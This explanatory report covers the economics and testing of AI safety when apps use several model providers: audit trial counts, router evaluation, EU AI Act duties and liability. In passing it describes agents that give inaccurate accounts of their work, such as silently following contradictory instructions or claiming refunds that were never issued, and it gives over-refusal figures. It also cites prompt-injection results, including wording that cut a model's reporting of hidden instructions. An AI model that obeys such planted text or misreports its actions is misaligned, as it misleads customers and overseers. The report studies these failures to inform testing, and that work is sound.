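Safeguards can matter more than the choice of model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) analysed published tests in which attackers hid instructions in the material an AI agent reads. GPT-4o did what the attacker wanted in 47.7% of cases with no defence and 6.8% with the strongest defence. The paper concludes that developers should treat each combination of model and defence as a separate member of their pool of models, since a result for GPT-4o with one defence doesn't cover GPT-4o with another.

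The same words can also have opposite effects on different models. For *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) asked 45 models to choose between two reasonable options, such as two names for a cat. Adding "right?" to one option made some models up to 32 percentage points more likely to agree with it and others up to 32 points less likely. The effect changed direction within each family of models as new releases came out:

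| Family | Effect of "right?" on agreement, earlier to later models |
|---|---|
| GPT | +4 to −28 points |
| Claude | +7 to −32 points |
| Qwen | +16 to −11 points |

The shop may have told an older model not to agree too readily when a customer writes "I'm still inside the return period, right?" The same instruction could make a newer model too reluctant to confirm a valid return. Parikh's questions had no right answer, so the shop would have to test this with questions about its own return policy.

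The software that runs an agent can matter too. Parikh gave coding agents instructions that contradicted the documentation they were working with. Gemini 3.5 Flash followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction in three of six replies in Google's Gemini CLI, and in all six in another program, OpenCode. With so few replies, a gap that large in either direction would appear by chance about 18% of the time. But Claude Opus 5 never did this in OpenCode, and the difference between zero and six out of six is much harder to explain by chance.

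Changing the backup model can also change whether a safeguard works. Some defences rely on the agent noticing hidden instructions and reporting them. In one set of tests Bhatti and Vaddina examined, attacks caused harm in 0.4% of episodes where the agent reported the instructions and 63% of episodes where it didn't. The same AI judge labelled both the reports and the harm, which may exaggerate the gap. An attacker who knew the target was GPT-5.4 could choose wording that cut its reporting rate from 22.6% to 3.0%.

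They then used the logs to simulate an app that passes a task to a backup whenever the first model doesn't report anything. The attack sent more tasks to the backup, and the estimated harm went up or down depending on which model that was. If the shop audits this safeguard with B as the backup, it can't assume the result holds for C.

### The arithmetic of testing

Suppose the shop wants to show that a model wrongly pays out on fewer than 0.1% of fraudulent refund requests. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of no failures in n independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. So after 3,000 trials with no failures, the shop can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%.

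One failure raises the number of trials needed from 3,000 to about 4,700. Even a model with a true failure rate of 0.05%, half the limit, may need the extra trials, because it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 without a failure.

The assistant has four configurations, because it answers chats and emails, each with and without permission to issue refunds. Testing all four takes 12,000 trials for one model and 60,000 for five.

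The app may also hand a task from one model to another partway through. If A hands over to B, B has to continue from A's notes and half-finished actions. A handover from B to A needs a separate test, so with five models there are 5 × 4 = 20 ordered pairs to test. The table assumes that handovers happen in only one of the four configurations.

| Models in the pool | Trials of single models | Ordered pairs | Trials of handovers | Total |
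|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12,000 | 0 | 0 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 24,000 | 2 | 6,000 | 30,000 |
| 3 | 36,000 | 6 | 18,000 | 54,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 20 | 60,000 | 120,000 |

When one of the five models changes, the shop has to repeat that model's 12,000 trials and test the eight pairs that include it, which takes 36,000 trials in total. If each model has three new releases a year, the shop has to run 540,000 trials a year, compared with 36,000 for an app that uses only one model.

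Checking the results costs more than running the models. At $0.24 a trial, Costa's figure for a support ticket on Claude Sonnet 5, 60,000 trials cost $14,400. If a person then spends two minutes checking each result, the checking takes 2,000 hours. Another model could do most of the checking, but it would make mistakes. If it missed a tenth of the failures, the shop would need about 3,300 trials instead of 3,000 to support the same claim. Models used as judges also tend to score a model's answers too highly when that model makes mistakes similar to their own, so a judge that works well on A's answers may miss more failures in B's.

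The shop can reduce the testing. Showing a failure rate below 1% takes only about 300 trials, and that may be enough for questions about delivery times. The shop can also allow handovers only from A to B, which leaves one pair to test instead of 20.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent and resemble the requests the app will get. Running 30 fake-receipt stories 100 times each gives 3,000 results, but those results are weak evidence of how the model will respond to a different story.

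### When the requests are new

Bhatti and Vaddina measured how well a choice of model works for unfamiliar kinds of request. Their main data came from HELM Safety, a public test with results for 44 models on 393 requests in seven categories. They chose the safest model on some of the requests, then compared it on the rest with the model that was safest there. They call the difference in safety between the two the selection cost.

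When both sets of requests came from the same categories, the model chosen in advance gave harmful answers only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points more often than the best model in hindsight, depending on the number of models in the pool. When the new requests came from categories left out of the first set, the gap rose to between 4.5 and 11.3 points. With pools of five models, for example, the model chosen in advance gave harmful answers to 16.2% of the new requests, compared with 6.5% for the best model in hindsight. Similarly, a shop that picked its model by testing for fraud could find that another model would have been safer against attempts to get customers' addresses.

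This also distorts evaluations of safety routers, which send each request to the model they expect to cause the least harm. In one major benchmark for routers, researchers compare each router with the single model that did best on the test data, which nobody could have identified in advance. The paper's title refers to this unrealistically low baseline for harm as a "false floor".

Routers looked better once the hindsight was removed, but they still helped little on new categories. They predicted which model would cause harm much less accurately on new categories than on familiar ones, scoring 0.65 compared with 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In 82% to 91% of the pools, the router sent every new request to the same model a developer would have chosen without a router. On familiar categories, it beat even the best single model in hindsight on average. An evaluation that uses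 only familiar requests can therefore make a safety router look much more useful than it will be against new attacks.

The size of the effect is uncertain. On HELM Safety, removing 100 requests about copyright cut the difference between new and familiar categories for pairs of models from 4.1 points to 1.1. For the full pool of 44 models, the selection cost on new categories was 11.3 points when a harmful rating from either of two AI judges was enough, but 1.2 points with one judge alone. The effect met the standard of evidence that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance on only three of seven safety datasets. Some of the others had little room for an effect because some models caused no harm.

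An audit that tests only for harm can also favour a model that refuses too much. The least harmful of the 44 models refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model, so an audit needs to include harmless requests too.

### Cheap tests for every release

Parikh's method is far cheaper than an audit. Each test gives the same questions or tasks to models from many companies, and the scoring rules stay the same for the next release. The chat tests cost a median of three cents per model. The coding-agent tests cost about two dollars per configuration, so the shop could test five models in four configurations each for about $40.

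The scoring depends on the task. For a yes-or-no question, a simple program can check the answer. For longer replies, a person reads a sample and lists behaviours to look for, then models from several companies check every reply against the list. For agents, the software records what the agent did so that researchers can compare it with what the agent reported. The shop could use this comparison to catch an assistant that tells a customer a refund is coming but never issues it.

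Tests this small can find big changes but will probably miss rare failures. Parikh ran each coding agent 18 times, with three attempts at each of six scenarios. If a new release raised a failure rate to 20%, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 18 independent runs would be 98%. If the rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the chance would be only 17%. A clean result from 18 runs shows only that the rate is probably below 15%.

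The shop could use the cheap test to decide when to pay for a bigger one. Parikh warns that providers update models and settings without notice, so the shop could run the test every week and stop sending refund requests to any model whose results change sharply. It would also need to add new questions regularly, because companies may train later models on a public test. Parikh used only one wording for each behaviour and turned off the models' reasoning where possible, so an app that uses reasoning may get different results.

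### Reviews that each provider adds

Testing is only part of the work. Costa describes a company with three providers that has to carry out three security reviews and negotiate three agreements on how providers store and use its data. It also has to compare three sets of documents about the models, which differ in content, detail and how often the providers update them.

The company then has to account for each provider under several sets of rules. In the United States, a hospital needs a separate agreement on patient data with each provider, and a bank may have to review each model family it gets from an outside provider. A company certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, has to include every provider in its management system. Software for tracking these duties helps, but Costa points out that it can't supply information that providers don't publish.

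Costa writes that each provider "multiplies, rather than adds to" the burden, but the tasks on the list only add up, since three providers mean three security reviews and three agreements. Handover testing grows faster, from two pairs with two models to 20 with five. Some provider reviews carry over from one model to the next. A security review of Anthropic should remain useful when the shop moves from one Claude model to another, whereas a move to Google's Gemini requires a new review as well as new tests.

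### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as Claude and GPT, and for the systems companies build with them. It uses "provider" for the company responsible for either. Here, "provider" still means the company that develops the model, and "maker" means the company that builds the app.

The strictest rules for apps cover "high-risk" uses such as ranking job applicants. The shop's support assistant probably isn't one of them. Lawmakers postponed these rules in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives the current dates:

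| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for companies that develop general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses listed in the Act, including hiring and education |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products |

#### The app's maker

When the high-risk rules apply, the maker of a hiring app will need a conformity assessment, which checks the app against the Act's requirements, including those on accuracy and human oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Schnurr explains that this is a change not foreseen in the first assessment that either affects the app's compliance or alters its purpose.

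Replacing an app's model may require a new assessment. Schnurr considers a hiring app whose maker moves to a newer model, significantly changing the app's accuracy. The need for a new assessment depends largely on whether the first one provided for the change. The maker of an app that multi-homes therefore has a reason to include every model it might use from the start, even though the first assessment will cost more. If the assessment covers only one model, the maker may need a new assessment before it can use another, and it can't complete one during an outage.

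Under existing EU guidance on product rules, a company doing a new assessment can reuse tests of the parts that a change doesn't affect. Schnurr also suggests checking periodically whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on what counts as one.

The law will stop the hiring app's maker from skipping a required assessment. If that assessment costs $80,000 and integration costs $2,000, the maker will switch models only if doing so saves more than $82,000. The added cost will prevent some dangerous switches and some harmless ones. The shop will still be able to skip its audit unless other laws or its contracts require one.

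#### The model's provider

Companies that develop general-purpose models must document them and give information to the companies that build on them. Many follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Its signatories promise to keep documentation current for every model, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires testing throughout a model's life, but it covers only models that pose "systemic risk" and not the apps built on them. A provider can therefore meet its duties without testing the hiring app.

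Even the Code's method for carrying safety evidence from one model to another works mainly within one company. Signatories must have outside experts evaluate their models, unless a model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, this exemption depends on the models having similar test results and designs, and a company usually has that information only about its own models.

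The high-risk rules will also require model providers to help the app's maker. The European Commission's *Article 25* page sets out two duties:

- If a company turns a general-purpose AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must share technical documents and known failure modes, and give access for testing. This doesn't apply if the provider has clearly ruled out high-risk use.
- The maker of a high-risk app and each company that supplies a model, tool or service for it must agree in writing on the information and access the maker needs.

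An app that uses models from five providers would need five such agreements, and probably a sixth with its gateway. Schnurr notes that it is unclear whether a provider that has ruled out high-risk use still owes the help described in the second duty. A company planning a hiring app should check this before adding a model to its pool.

An app's maker can become responsible for a model itself by retraining it, if the retraining takes at least a third of the computing power used to train the original. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) discusses this threshold. The maker doesn't take on that responsibility by choosing a different model.

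Companies still have little official guidance on how much testing is enough. By October 2026, European standards bodies had published only one of the planned standards for high-risk systems, and it covers quality management. The European Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models.

### Is it enough to audit the whole app?

A developer could object that customers use the app, not its models, so the shop should test the app as a whole and ignore which model answers. Testing this way would take 3,000 trials for each of the four configurations, no matter how many models were in the pool.

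Testing the whole app finds problems that tests of single models miss. Schnurr gives the example of a hospital with several AI systems that have each passed their own assessment. One estimates how risky an operation is for each patient, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of the patient's alarms. An update that improves the first system could make the second less reliable, even though the second system itself hasn't changed. In the shop, if A sorts messages and B answers them, a new version of A could similarly affect how well B answers.

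But a random sample of requests hardly tests the models that get little traffic. Suppose the app uses B only when A is down, which is 0.5% of the time. Of 3,000 trials that follow normal traffic, about 15 would reach B. If B failed 5% of the time, it would still have a 46% chance of passing all 15. The audit could correctly find an overall failure rate below 0.1%, but the rate would rise to 5% whenever A went down. An attacker who could steer requests to B wouldn't have to wait for an outage.

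The shop therefore has to force enough requests through each model and each permitted handover, so it still runs most of the trials that the whole-app audit was meant to avoid. A whole-app audit also goes out of date whenever any part changes. If each model has three releases a year, an app with five models gets a new release about every three and a half weeks.

The shop can avoid more retesting by relying on safeguards that don't depend on the model. For example, it can test its refund-limit code once and keep the result when it changes models. Bhatti and Vaddina found no successful attacks under four policies that restricted what an agent could do, although the logs suggest that the agents may have noticed the attacks themselves. But the shop can't write a similar rule for every risk. The quality of the assistant's advice to someone burned by a kettle still depends on the model, so the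 shop has to test that advice again with each new one.

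## Do providers spend more or less on safety when apps can leave easily?

The shop can test how safe a model is, but the model's safety depends largely on how much the provider spends on safety training, filters and testing. A provider whose customers can leave easily might spend more to keep them, or less to compete with rivals that are cheaper and refuse fewer requests.

### Two arguments about leaving

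The argument for easy exit is that a careless provider will lose its customers. This works only if apps can see how safe each model is, lose something themselves when a model does harm, and know which provider was responsible. They must also be able to switch providers easily, and multi-homing directly improves only this last condition.

The argument against easy exit is that the shop notices prices and refusals more than rare failures, which may harm its customers more than the shop itself. A provider that spends heavily on safety can look expensive and overcautious to the shop.

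Suppose A's safeguards cost $6,000 a year for a customer of the shop's size and prevent $15,000 of harm. A charges every app the same price. The shop looks one year ahead and moves to B if moving costs less than staying.

| What happens | Moving costs $40,000 | Moving costs $5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A drops the safeguards, and the shop sees and bears all $15,000 of harm | Stays | Leaves |
| A drops the safeguards, but only $3,000 of the harm falls on the shop | Stays | Stays |
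| A keeps the safeguards, and the shop sees only that refusals cost it $8,000 in sales | Stays | Leaves |

A can drop the safeguards and still keep the shop if switching providers is hard. If switching is easy, then to keep the shop A must keep the safeguards in the first case, can drop them in the second, and must loosen them in the third. Easy switching makes A respond to what the shop sees and pays for, which may not be safety.

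The switching cost matters less if A negotiates a separate price with each app. A can then charge $15,000 more for safeguards that visibly save the shop $15,000, whether switching costs $5,000 or $40,000.

### Who gains from a safer model

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses negotiated prices in more detail. One provider sells a model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. They act in this order:

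1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety.
2. Each agency negotiates its fee with the provider.
3. Each agency decides how much safety work to add.
4. The agencies compete for customers.

The agencies, not the provider, pay for accidents such as bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The provider can still charge more for a safer model because it saves the agencies money.

The provider may still spend too little. Suppose $1 million of safety training would save each of ten agencies $150,000, or $1.5 million in total. If the provider captures half of that in higher fees, it gets back only $750,000, so it doesn't do the training. The agencies would gain by jointly paying the $1 million, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided. Tsoy finds that the provider spends less when it charges by the amount of text than when it charges a flat subscription.

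Accidents don't always increase when the provider spends less on safety. In Tsoy's model, each agency adds its own safety work until any more would cost more than it saves. If the provider does less, the agencies do more, and safety falls only if the provider would have provided more safety than the agencies want. But ten agencies then repeat work the provider could have done once. Competition can also push them to do more than would maximise the industry's profits, because a safer agency has lower costs and takes business from its rivals. The shop has fewer options than these agencies if it uses a closed model that it can't retrain.

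Tsoy considers several providers only in an appendix, where each firm first pairs up with one of them. A firm that can threaten to leave pays a lower fee, but the providers spend as much on safety as before. The threat takes a fixed amount off the fee, so a provider still earns the same from each further improvement. The model needs some switching cost, because without one the providers would cut their prices until they earned nothing and left the market.

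Tsoy's formulas also suggest that splitting the market could reduce safety spending. A provider spends more when it serves more firms, because one round of training benefits them all. If two providers serve five agencies each, both have to pay for training, and each has half as many customers to recover the cost from as a single provider serving all ten would. The appendix doesn't cover firms that use several providers at once. The analysis also covers only ordinary accidents that become rarer with more training data, not catastrophes.

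### A weak rule can make an app less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, have a similar model with one provider and one app maker. The two agree how to split the revenue, then the provider does some safety work and the app maker adds more. In the simplest version, revenue equals the app's final safety level, and each side's cost is the square of the safety it adds. With an equal split, their formulas give these results:

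| Legal minimum | Provider adds | App maker adds | Final safety | Provider's profit | App maker's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.40 for the finished app | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 0.50 for the provider's model, 1.00 for the finished app | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, if the provider did nothing, the app's safety would reach only 0.25, and the provider's half of the revenue would be less than it could earn by doing its share. The 0.40 rule forces the app maker to raise safety to 0.40 itself, so the provider can do nothing and earn slightly more than by contributing. The app ends up less safe than it was without the rule.

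Safety rules that bind both sides make the app safer and leave both better off, because they make each side's promise to do more safety work believable. Without the rules, each would like to make that promise, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

Tsoy finds no such backfiring and attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of payment negotiations may be part of the reason. Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so it earns less if it leaves work to the agencies. Laufer and colleagues' provider has already secured half the revenue before it does its safety work.

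A second provider could also weaken the effect. Under the 0.40 rule, if a rival added 0.10 of the safety itself, the app maker's profit would be 0.11 instead of 0.04, and the rival would still earn 0.19. The app maker would have good reason to switch if it could see how much safety work each company had done.

### When one provider's effort is wasted

Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) classifies shared goods by how individual efforts combine. Only the smallest effort counts for a weakest-link good, and only the largest counts for a best-shot good. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applies the idea to computer systems and compares the weakest-link case to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point.

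The safety of the shop's pool is a weakest-link good when an attacker can choose the model. Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year and each success costs the shop $100. The models' harmful-compliance rates are 1% for A, 2% for B and 20% for C, as before. A's provider then halves A's rate to 0.5%.

| Models an attacker can reach | Yearly loss before | Yearly loss after |
|---|---|---|
| A only | $1,000 | $500 |
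| A and B | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| A, B and C | $20,000 | $20,000 |

A shop that used only A would pay up to $500 a year more for the improvement. With B or C in the pool, the improvement does nothing against these attackers, although it still helps with harmful requests that nobody steers to a particular model. Dropping C would save the shop $18,000. Easy exit therefore puts the most pressure on the worst provider, if the shop can identify it.

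Free riding means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Hirshleifer's theory predicts less of it with weakest-link goods than with best-shot goods, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that support this. Someone who neglects their part of the wall puts their own home at risk. But C's provider loses nothing when the shop pays out on a forged receipt, unless the shop leaves or a court makes the provider pay. In Varian's model, the party that gains least from reliability, relative to its costs, determines how reliable the system is for everyone.

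A pool is closer to a best-shot good when every model has to approve a refund, because one careful model is enough to stop a bad refund. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that adding backups can make such a system less reliable if people rely on each other. For example, one checker working alone might catch 95% of bad refunds. Two who each count on the other might catch only 70% each, or 91% together if their misses are independent. Providers usually don't know which other models an app uses, so they are unlikely to take less care because of the shop's pool. The shop's staff, however, might test A less carefully once B checks its work.

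### Do refusals drive customers away?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured what users did after a refusal. The study used chat logs in which the same model refused a request in one conversation and answered a nearly identical one in another, largely by chance. Of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with precise results, seven showed that a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message, and six showed no clear effect. For one model, Koala-13b, adjusting for what users had asked reduced the estimated drop from 21 points to 3.

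Refusals also do badly when people rate answers. Kireyev cites a 2025 study by Stefan Pasch of about 50,000 votes between pairs of answers. Refusing on ethical grounds cut a model's chance of winning from 36% to 8%. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people rated correct answers, invented answers, and refusals due to missing or conflicting information rather than safety. People were more satisfied with the invented answers than with the refusals, even though they recognised that the invented answers were less accurate. They also didn't think an assistant that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

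A provider can make refusals less off-putting without removing its safeguards. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that people reacted worst to flat refusals and least negatively to partial answers. Nahar and colleagues found that explanations helped when refusals were rare, but not when they were frequent.

These studies cover users rather than apps, and Kireyev's covers mostly older models. A user who ends a conversation also hasn't necessarily gone to another provider. No published study appears to measure how much traffic apps move because of refusals. Complaints can still change a provider's behaviour. Anthropic made Claude Fable 5's hidden limits visible in response to a backlash that, Fortune (2026) reported, began within hours of the model's release. But it kept the limits, which Willison had wanted it to drop.

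### Do apps pay for safety?

Apps pay more for some models, but no one seems to have measured how much of the extra is for safety. In early 2025, coding apps on OpenRouter used Claude 3.7 Sonnet heavily, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro was cheaper ($1.25 per million tokens, compared with $3) and scored higher on a coding test. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) suggests that Claude may have had strengths the test missed, had a better-known brand, or fit the apps better. Aubakirova and colleagues found that models costing 10% less were used only about 0.5–0.7% more. That finding compares different models, so it doesn't show what would happen if one provider cut its price.

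*Lumen-bench* (2026) found that the most expensive group of models had the lowest median rate of harmful actions. But each price group had only six to nine models, and results varied widely within groups. Expensive models may also sell because they are more capable.

Customers can leave their model provider. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that closed models from the four leading US companies carried only 23% of OpenRouter's traffic by July 2026. Closed models had carried about 80% in mid-2025, but that figure includes closed models from all companies, and the four US companies' total usage kept growing. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) also warns that OpenRouter attracts the buyers most sensitive to price and capability, while large companies that have tested their systems around one model switch more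 slowly. Those companies may care more about safety, but their contracts are private.

A direct test would offer developers two models with the same price and abilities but different published safety results, and see which they chose.

### Which provider caused the failure?

The shop can't leave the right provider unless it knows which one was at fault. Suppose it sends 10,000 refund requests to each of A and B, and A wrongly pays two while B wrongly pays six. If the two models were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would happen 29% of the time. At the same failure rates, ten times as many requests would produce about 20 and 60 failures, and chance would then be a very unlikely explanation. Splitting traffic among more providers leaves less evidence about each one, but it lets the shop compare them on the same work.

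Even a clear failure may have several causes. Each company in the chain can add hidden instructions to a request, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that none of them can see what the others added. A biased answer could come from the shop's instructions, someone else's, or the combination. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that an open-weight model is effectively a different service on each host, so a log that records only the model's name may not be enough to trace a failure. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes an "accountability horizon": companies see little beyond the firms they have contracts with. If the shop buys through a gateway, it may see little of what the provider does.

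### Liability, minimum standards and published comparisons

Liability can make the shop consider harm to its customers when it chooses a provider. In the earlier example, B was $10,000 a year cheaper than A and moving to it cost $5,000, but B leaked addresses, which cost customers $15,000. If the law makes the shop pay for the leaks, moving costs it $20,000 to save $10,000, so it stays with A.

Moving existing liability from the shop to the provider may have little effect on safety spending. If a law shifts $40,000 of the shop's yearly accident costs to the provider, Tsoy's model predicts that the provider will raise its fee by the same amount and neither company will change its spending on safety. New liability for harm that nobody pays for now increases safety spending if the companies can prevent most of the harm. If they can't, it may mostly reduce their profits and what they can afford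 to spend.

It is also hard to divide liability among providers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a company with no liability will do too little to prevent harm, and that product-liability law is hard to apply to model providers. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) suggests borrowing from US law on polluted sites, under which each contributor pays a share unless it can show that it shouldn't. That would help victims who can't trace a failure. But if C causes $100,000 of harm and the law divides the cost by traffic, A pays $60,000, B pays $30,000, and C pays only $10,000. A and B would need the shop's logs to show that C was at fault.

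Varian's analysis favours a negligence rule for weakest-link systems, under which a company pays only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Strict liability makes a company pay even if it was careful. In Varian's model, this can fully compensate the other party for any failure, so that party has no reason to make an effort, even though a weakest-link system needs effort from everyone. The argument applies less directly when the victims are outsiders, because a court can make several companies pay them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies strict liability to defective components and software, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

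Minimum standards suit a weakest-link pool because they raise the lowest level. A rule that no model may comply with more than 2% of harmful test requests would force C's provider to improve or stop selling to the shop, without anyone having to trace a failure first. Laufer and colleagues' results suggest setting standards for both the provider and the app maker. In Tsoy's model, a standard for either one doesn't reduce safety, but a very strict one can drive the provider out of the market or deter firms from using AI. Like the shop's audit, the official test would also have to check for mistaken refusals.

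Published comparisons, such as the safety rankings described earlier, are probably the cheapest remedy. They show the shop differences that it could never find in its own traffic, and they let a safer provider charge for its safety. They also work better when leaving is easy, because the shop can act on what it reads. But in the example of the leaked addresses, a ranking alone would not change the shop's decision, because it would still save $5,000 by switching to B, even knowing that B was less safe.
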